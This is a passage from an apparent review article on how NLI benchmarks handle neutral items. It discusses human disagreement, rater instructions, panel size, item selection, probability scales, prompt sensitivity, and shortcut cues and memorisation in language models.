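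Where records exist, researchers can check both a model's estimate and its stated uncertainty. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to give a probability distribution for each of 178 statistics from datasets on health, jobs and company finance, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Most models' estimates were no more accurate than ones based on five records from the dataset, and the models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. All six models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

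Records of this kind rarely exist for everyday inferences. In *Always Tell Me The Odds*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) say that probabilities are easy to check against census data or controlled problems, but that such labels are rare for common-sense reasoning and human estimates are often "subjective and noisy". They propose also testing whether a model's probabilities rank hypotheses sensibly and lead to good decisions. But they hypothesise that better probabilities should support decisions closer to those people make, so their approach still relies on human judgement.

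Even with unlimited records, someone would have to decide which cases to count. "A drought occurred in the region" doesn't specify the region, the crops or the length of the drought, and each choice could give a different frequency. SNLI doesn't fully avoid this problem, even though its premises describe real photos that could show whether a hypothesis was true. When Riedler and colleagues showed people the photos, all five raters agreed on only 92 of the 225 items.

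### Could the human ratings be wrong?

The main objection to using human answers is that people may themselves be miscalibrated. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) gives an example from outside NLI. When asked for a random number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time. People also favour 7. A model that matched people would be more human-like, but it would not be choosing numbers at random.

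Whether people are overconfident in their labels depends, as it does for models, on whether an item can have more than one correct label. Raters in Riedler and colleagues' study felt fairly sure of their answers even on items that divided them three to two. If each of those items has one correct label, at most three of the five raters were right, and their confidence looks excessive. If both readings are legitimate, all five may have been right to feel sure.

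The usual reply is that inferences from everyday language often have no standard other than human judgement. Kamath and colleagues say that accuracy isn't meaningful for probabilistic inferences because they have no hard labels. This reply is strongest when the question is what a sentence conveys. If nearly everyone who hears that the coffee is warm concludes that it isn't hot, it would be odd to say that they all misunderstood the speaker.

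Human ratings are a weaker standard when the question is what happens in the world. Once someone has specified which droughts to count, crops die in a certain share of them, whether or not anyone has recorded that share. People's ratings may be the best available estimate of it, but they can still be wrong. The Liddy item involves both meaning and fact, because raters had to decide what "better" conveys and perhaps also how likely it was that there were only two campaigns.

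### What would show overconfidence

Models avoid medium ratings on ProbCOPA, which is evidence that they differ from people. Kamath and colleagues also connect this to earlier findings that models are overconfident, but a difference from people doesn't by itself show overconfidence. Suppose people rate a hypothesis at 60, a model rates it at 90, and it turns out to be true in 85% of such cases. The model's rating is more extreme but much closer to the real frequency. ProbCOPA doesn't record outcomes, so it can't show whether cases like this are common. Kamath and colleagues note that they studied how likely models consider an inference, not how sure models are of that estimate, which places their work somewhat outside ordinary research on confidence.

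To test whether a model is overconfident about people's answers, researchers could ask it how likely a randomly chosen person is to pick the same answer it did. They would then group the items by the model's stated probability and check how often people picked that answer. If the model said 90% but only 70% of people agreed, it would be overconfident. Tao and colleagues provide evidence of this kind. They found gaps of 28 and 36 points in NLI models before correction, and they describe the uncorrected models as severely overconfident. However, these were older classifiers trained on single labels, so the result may not apply to current chat models.

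The confidence scores of a current model, GPT-5.6 Terra, are harder to interpret. They averaged over 90 on ChaosNLI although the model's predictions were well off, but Lail asked for confidence in a whole predicted distribution. A score of 90 then doesn't correspond to any single event that should happen 90% of the time, so it can't be too high in the sense that ECE measures. If Lail had asked how likely the prediction was to fall within 0.1 of the true shares, the scores could have been compared with how often it did.

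For the other two targets, the test needs items with provable labels or events with known outcomes. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) tested 17 models against outcomes from US census data. When probabilities were taken from multiple-choice answers, instruction-tuned models were overconfident, while base models overestimated the uncertainty. The tuned models were much better calibrated when asked to state a probability. Overconfidence in a model's answer-token probabilities may therefore not extend to the likelihoods it states.

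## How benchmark design changes the result

A model's score on neutral items depends partly on what benchmark designers tell the raters, how many raters they ask, which items they keep and how they turn the model's output into a score. Some of these choices can reverse a conclusion.

### Instructions for raters

Datasets define neutral in different words. SNLI and ChaosNLI used brief wording for untrained workers. Two more specialised datasets, *Beyond Memorization* (2025) on phrasal constructions and *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) on negation, spell the labels out more fully:

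| Dataset | Entailment | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (instructions for writers) | "Definitely" a true description of the photo | "Might be" a true description |
| ChaosNLI | Definitely correct | Neither |
| *Beyond Memorization* | Must be true given the premise | May or may not be true given the premise |
| *Not another Negation Benchmark* | Must be true if the premise is true | Can be true or false, and the context doesn't allow a specific judgement |

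The last definition doesn't cover hypotheses that are probable but not certain. A woman wearing headphones may or may not be listening to music, but the context allows the fairly specific judgement that she probably is. A rater who follows the wording closely has no label for this case. The two annotators who used this definition handled such cases with linguistic tests, such as whether a speaker who has stated the premise could go on to deny the hypothesis.

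Comparing these datasets can't isolate the effect of the wording, because their items and raters also differ. *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* (Kalouli, Hu and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a controlled test. The researchers took 100 random MNLI items from ChaosNLI and asked crowdworkers to label each one twice, once "as a judge in court" and once as "a person on the street". Ten workers saw each item, and the researchers dropped the answers of 8 of the 50 workers because they failed a check.

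The workers chose neutral most often on 66 of the 100 items as judges, but on only 21 as people on the street. On 38 items, the majority choice switched from neutral to entailment. With ChaosNLI's ordinary instructions, neutral was the most common choice on 36% of all the MNLI items. One item resembles the Liddy item. Its premise is that most of the magazine *Slate* won't appear next week, the last of its summer weeks off, and its hypothesis is that *Slate* won't be published much this summer. The ChaosNLI votes were 62 for entailment, 31 for neutral and 7 for contradiction. Kalouli's workers chose neutral as judges and entailment as people on the street.

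A model that answers entailment on such items would appear to predict entailment too often when scored against the first set of labels, but accurate when scored against the second. The size of the shift is less certain, because asking someone for two labels side by side suggests that the labels should differ. The result also makes it more plausible that the 31 people who chose neutral for *Slate* were applying a strict standard, but it doesn't show that they were.

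Kalouli and colleagues first developed the scheme on SICK, a 2014 corpus of 9,927 pairs of simple sentences taken from captions. The two standards led to different labels on only 307 of these pairs, or 3%. This is probably an underestimate, because the researchers checked only about a third of the corpus by hand and assumed that the standards agreed on the rest. Even so, the choice of standard seems to matter far more on contested items than on ordinary captions.

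The choice between logical and common-sense labels also affects what models learn. In the test half of SICK, the two labels differed for 149 pairs. After training on logical labels, RoBERTa matched the logical label on 50% of these pairs and the common-sense label on 38%. After training on common-sense labels, it matched the logical label on 36% and the common-sense label on 50%.

Nighojkar and colleagues object that Kalouli's team never define "strict", so the problem of defining what is neutral becomes one of defining what is strictly logical. The courtroom wording has the same weakness, because a judge in a civil case decides on the balance of probabilities, a much looser standard than logic.

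### One situation or two

Raters also have to decide whether the premise and hypothesis describe the same situation. In one SNLI item, the premise is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road." All five annotators chose contradiction. That label is right if both sentences describe one scene, as captions of a single photo would. If they describe different scenes, the answer is neutral, because one car can start in front of a crowd while another is on a lonely road.

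SICK's original annotators had no rule about whether to assume that both sentences described the same situation, and they sometimes marked sentence A as contradicting B but not B as contradicting A. When Kalouli and colleagues relabelled the corpus, they assumed a shared situation wherever they could. Under the logical standard, 699 pairs, about one in eight of the original neutral pairs, moved from neutral to contradiction. In one, a man, a woman and two girls are walking on the beach in the premise and sitting on it in the hypothesis.

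In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the two sentences in a pair can't be assumed to refer to the same thing. Their benchmark, RefNLI, pairs factual claims with sentences from Wikipedia pages that are mostly about something else. Of its 1,143 pairs, 905 are neutral and 135 are ambiguous, because the label depends on what a word such as "he" refers to. A T5 model trained on SNLI alone recognised only 22% of the neutral pairs, and 92% of its contradiction labels were wrong. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, given eight worked examples, recognised 90% of the neutral pairs, but 63% of its contradiction labels were wrong.

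These error rates are higher than they would be on a random sample, because the researchers included only pairs that an older NLI model had labelled entailment or contradiction. The models are also several generations old. But the result shows that a model can fail on neutral items because it learned an assumption from the training data, even if it understands both sentences.

The same assumption may explain some human disagreement, since ChaosNLI's workers had no instructions about it. Chen and colleagues read 500 SNLI items and 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI and found ambiguous references in 47% and 46% of them, respectively. Neutral was the majority label more often on the items with ambiguous references than on the others.

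Their evidence that ambiguity makes people disagree is weaker. They correlated the numbers of neutral and contradiction votes across items, and took a value near −1 to mean that raters distinguished the two labels. On SNLI, the correlation was −0.61 for items with ambiguous references and −0.23 for the rest. By that reading, raters distinguished the labels better when the reference was ambiguous, which is the opposite of what the researchers concluded.

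### The number of raters

As the Liddy item showed, a small panel can give an item a neutral label that most people would reject. If 32% of people favour neutral, the chance that it gets at least three of five independent votes is

10 × 0.32³ × 0.68² + 5 × 0.32⁴ × 0.68 + 0.32⁵ = 0.152 + 0.036 + 0.003 = 0.19

A larger panel makes this less likely:

| Number of raters | Chance that more than half choose neutral (%) |
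|---|---|
| 3 | 24 |
| 5 | 19 |
| 9 | 13 |
| 25 | 3 |

The calculation simplifies the real procedure, because the five votes weren't all independent. If the writer of the hypothesis meant it to be neutral, one vote was already neutral, so a neutral label needed only two of the other four votes, which raises its chance to 38%.

Five raters are enough for clear items. If 95% of people would choose entailment, the chance that at least three of five choose something else is about one in a thousand.

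### The selection of items

ChaosNLI includes only items whose winning label got exactly three of the five original votes, which makes the original labels look less reliable than they are. If many items had the Liddy item's 66/32/2 split, five independent voters would label 19% of them neutral by majority. Among the items that met ChaosNLI's rule, that share would be 31%, because the rule excludes the many items on which four or five voters chose entailment. The shares of labels that changed on re-rating are therefore probably higher than they would be across the full corpora.

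In their study of reasoning texts, Chen and colleagues say that ChaosNLI also includes items on which models had missed the majority label. Including those items would have biased the set against models, but the selection rule that Nie and colleagues give for the two NLI parts uses only the human votes.

Leaving out items without a majority, as people who use SNLI and MNLI usually do, creates the opposite problem. If a population splits evenly among three labels, five voters will produce no majority 37% of the time. With the Liddy item's split, this happens only 3% of the time, and with a split between two labels it can't happen. Dropping items therefore removes many of the most contested ones, while items that divide people between neutral and entailment stay in the benchmark with a single label.

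Stricter selection of pairs can remove most of the difficulty. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, had two language models write hypotheses for new premises, asked volunteers to label the pairs, and kept only the pairs that every volunteer gave the intended label. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right on 98% of the pairs written in MNLI's style and 82% of those in MNLI itself. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 98% and 72%, respectively.

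The new pairs may be easier for other reasons, such as plainer wording. But a benchmark that keeps only items on which people agree can't test whether a model can detect disagreement, so a model that is always certain would look ideal.

### Scales and averages

*Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (2019) introduced UNLI, which replaced the three labels with a probability. Crowdworkers saw 61,597 pairs from SNLI and used a slider to estimate how likely each hypothesis was, given its premise. Most of the pairs had a neutral label, and the researchers chose premises with at least five neutral hypotheses so that people's ratings of these could be compared. These are the ratings for one premise, "A man is singing into a microphone":

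| Neutral hypothesis | Average rating (%) |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song. | 95 |
| A man is performing on stage. | 84 |
| A male performer is singing a special and meaningful song. | 15 |
| A man performing in a bar. | 14 |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. | 0.6 |

All five hypotheses have the same label, but their ratings cover almost the whole scale. This is the best argument for collecting ratings, because accuracy on these items would not measure whether a model orders them as people do.

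The slider had 10,000 steps. People are more sensitive to the difference between 0% and 1% than between 50% and 51%, so the researchers made the scale finer at its ends. They converted a slider position *x* to a probability with a logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − 5000)))

A larger β stretches the ends of the scale more. Two people rated each pair, a third rated it if the first two differed by 20 points or more, and the average became the pair's score.

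A BERT model trained on these scores reached a correlation of 0.63 with them on new items. The same model reached 0.41 when it saw only the hypotheses, so some of its success came from knowing which statements tend to be likely regardless of the premise. The researchers describe the full model as approaching human performance, which they measured with new ratings from the same pool of workers. That is a low standard if the scores are noisy. If individual ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of two ratings will typically be about 14 points from the population average.

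The main criticism, from Nighojkar and colleagues, is that an average can hide opposed ratings, which also distorts the scoring of models. If three raters answer 5, 95 and 95, the official score is 65. A model that answers 95 agrees with two of the three raters but is marked 30 points off, while a model that answers 65 gets a perfect score. Averaging therefore favours middle answers on items that divide people. If a benchmark had many such items, averaging would exaggerate a finding like ProbCOPA's, that models avoid the middle of the scale. ProbCOPA itself avoids this problem because it keeps the individual ratings.

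UNLI's published scores are also hard to reconstruct. The researchers don't report the values of β or whether they averaged before or after the conversion, and the order matters. If the conversion turns two slider positions into 50% and 98%, averaging the probabilities gives 74%, but averaging the positions first gives 88%.

Nighojkar and colleagues also argue that raters didn't know where neutral belonged on the scale. The slider ran from "impossible" to "very likely", and the scores of neutral items cluster near 0 as well as near the middle. Some raters may have used 0 to mean "not entailed". But the singing man example suggests that a rating near 0 can also be sensible, because a hypothesis that adds several specific details, such as the anthem and the stadium, is improbable. The UNLI score of 0.88 for another pair is more clearly a fault. The pair describes a woman sitting on a ledge,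 with the hypothesis "A man sits on a ledge", and four of its five SNLI labels were contradiction.

Kalouli and colleagues have a more basic objection to graded scales. If the premise is that a man is painting and the hypothesis is that he is drawing, they ask why a rater should answer 50% rather than 40% or 60%. They prefer two labels: contradiction by strict logic, because he can't paint and draw the same picture at once, and entailment by common sense, because many people use the words interchangeably. Two labels describe this pair better than a single number, but wouldn't help with the singing man example, where the five hypotheses differ mainly in how likely they are.

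### Prompts and scoring

With the items and human labels fixed, the prompt can still change how models rank. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five small open models on MNLI with between zero and fifteen worked examples. They took each model's most probable label as its answer and repeated the test with ten different sets of examples. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the three labels:

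| Model | F1 without examples | Best F1 | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 15 examples |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.72 | 10 examples |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 1 entailment example |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.51 | 0.81 | 15 examples |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1 entailment example |

With no examples in the prompt, Phi-4-mini ranked fourth of the five models. With one to five examples, it did worse, giving almost every item the same label. With fifteen, it nearly matched Gemma, a model more than twice its size. A researcher who tested only three examples would have concluded that Phi-4-mini couldn't do the task. The best scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose each model's best prompt using the same items on which they report its score.

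When the prompt had only one example, the example's label affected the model's answers. Dikaios and colleagues used total variation distance to compare how often a model chose each label with how often that label was correct. On this balanced test, the distance can't exceed 0.67. For Llama 3.2 3B, it was 0.26 without examples, 0.28 with an entailment example and 0.61 with a neutral one, so with the neutral example the model used one label for nearly everything. Small changes in prompt wording had a small but measurable effect.

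Changing the order of the labels can also change a model's answer, as it did for some of the models on Li and colleagues' panel. If a model favours whichever option comes first, a fixed order makes it appear to prefer one label. Averaging the model's probabilities over all six possible orders of the three labels puts each label in each position equally often.

A model's preference for a particular label, wherever it appears, needs a different correction. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtract the model's average score for each label over the whole test from that label's score on each item, then choose the label with the highest result. When they deleted all the nouns from MNLI items, the change led DeepSeek-V4-Pro to give 87% of them the same label. The model kept only 22% of its advantage over guessing before the correction, compared with 49% after it.

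This correction suits tests with equal numbers of each label. Neutral is the majority label on more than half the items in the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, so the correction could remove a preference for neutral that the model should have.

Hu and colleagues' results showed that reading token probabilities and asking for a number can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. A researcher who used only token probabilities might conclude that a tuned model can't represent disagreement, when it can at least estimate it if asked.

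### Cues and memorisation

A model might get items right without judging the inference. Workers who write a contradiction often add a word such as "not" or "never", so the hypothesis alone can reveal the label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in MNLI's hypotheses, and it labelled 54% of the test items correctly without seeing a premise, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. A model may also have seen the test items during training, since MNLI has been online for years.

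To find out which explanation fits better, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis damaged the items and measured how much of its performance each model kept:

R = 100 × (damaged score − chance) / (original score − chance)

Removing every noun cut GPT-4o's accuracy on MNLI from 82% to 61%, so it kept a little over half of its advantage over guessing. The seven language models that answered directly, along with RoBERTa, kept 36% to 72% of their advantage on MNLI. They kept 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. The share fell least for Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, from 43% on MNLI to 38% on ANLI.

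Memorisation didn't explain the difference. For the four open models, items whose premises appear in a large public training corpus lost about as much as other items. The strongest test used the newly written items, whose premises came from Wikipedia text published after 1 September 2026. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and others followed instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. No model could have seen either kind:

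| What remained of each item | Performance kept, MNLI style (%) | Performance kept, without cues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

All eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the other items when only the nouns were removed. The pattern reversed in all seven models tested when only nouns and verbs were left. We would expect this if the models were using words such as "not", which the second test removes, as cues.

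The models also scored 93% to 98% on undamaged items that lacked the cues, so they don't need them. A high MNLI score doesn't show which method a model used. The comparison is limited because most new items had only one volunteer's label, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and the hypotheses without cues were longer.

The study doesn't report results for neutral items separately, and it checked whether models had memorised the sentences, not the votes. ChaosNLI's vote counts have been public since 2020, so a recent model could in principle have learned some of them. A close match with human votes would be more convincing on items whose ratings had never been published.

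Models can also rely on world knowledge instead of the premise. On yes-or-no biomedical questions, the models kept 64% to 89% of their performance without the evidence passage, probably because they already knew many of the answers. Similarly, a model could label a neutral hypothesis as entailed because it is true, even though the premise doesn't entail it.

### A benchmark that could answer the question

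A benchmark for graded judgement on neutral items would need the following:

- New premises and hypotheses, written after the models' training data ends and without the known cues. The designers should take a random sample and keep every item, whether or not people agree on it. A model that sees only the hypotheses should serve as a baseline.
- The same instructions for people and models, including whether both sentences describe one situation. Each person should answer two separate questions: whether the hypothesis must be true, and how likely it is from 0 to 100. Kalouli and colleagues estimate that their two-label scheme takes 1.5 times as long as collecting one label.
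- About 100 raters per item, some of whom should rate the same items again weeks later, so that researchers can separate one person's doubt from disagreement between people.
- Every individual rating, available to researchers on request but kept off the public web.
- Several prompt wordings and all six label orders for models. Answer-token probabilities, stated likelihoods and predictions of the human vote should have separate scores.
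- Two human comparisons, one showing how far a second group's ratings are from the first group's and the other showing how far a typical individual is. An even split across the labels should appear beside them as the score to beat.
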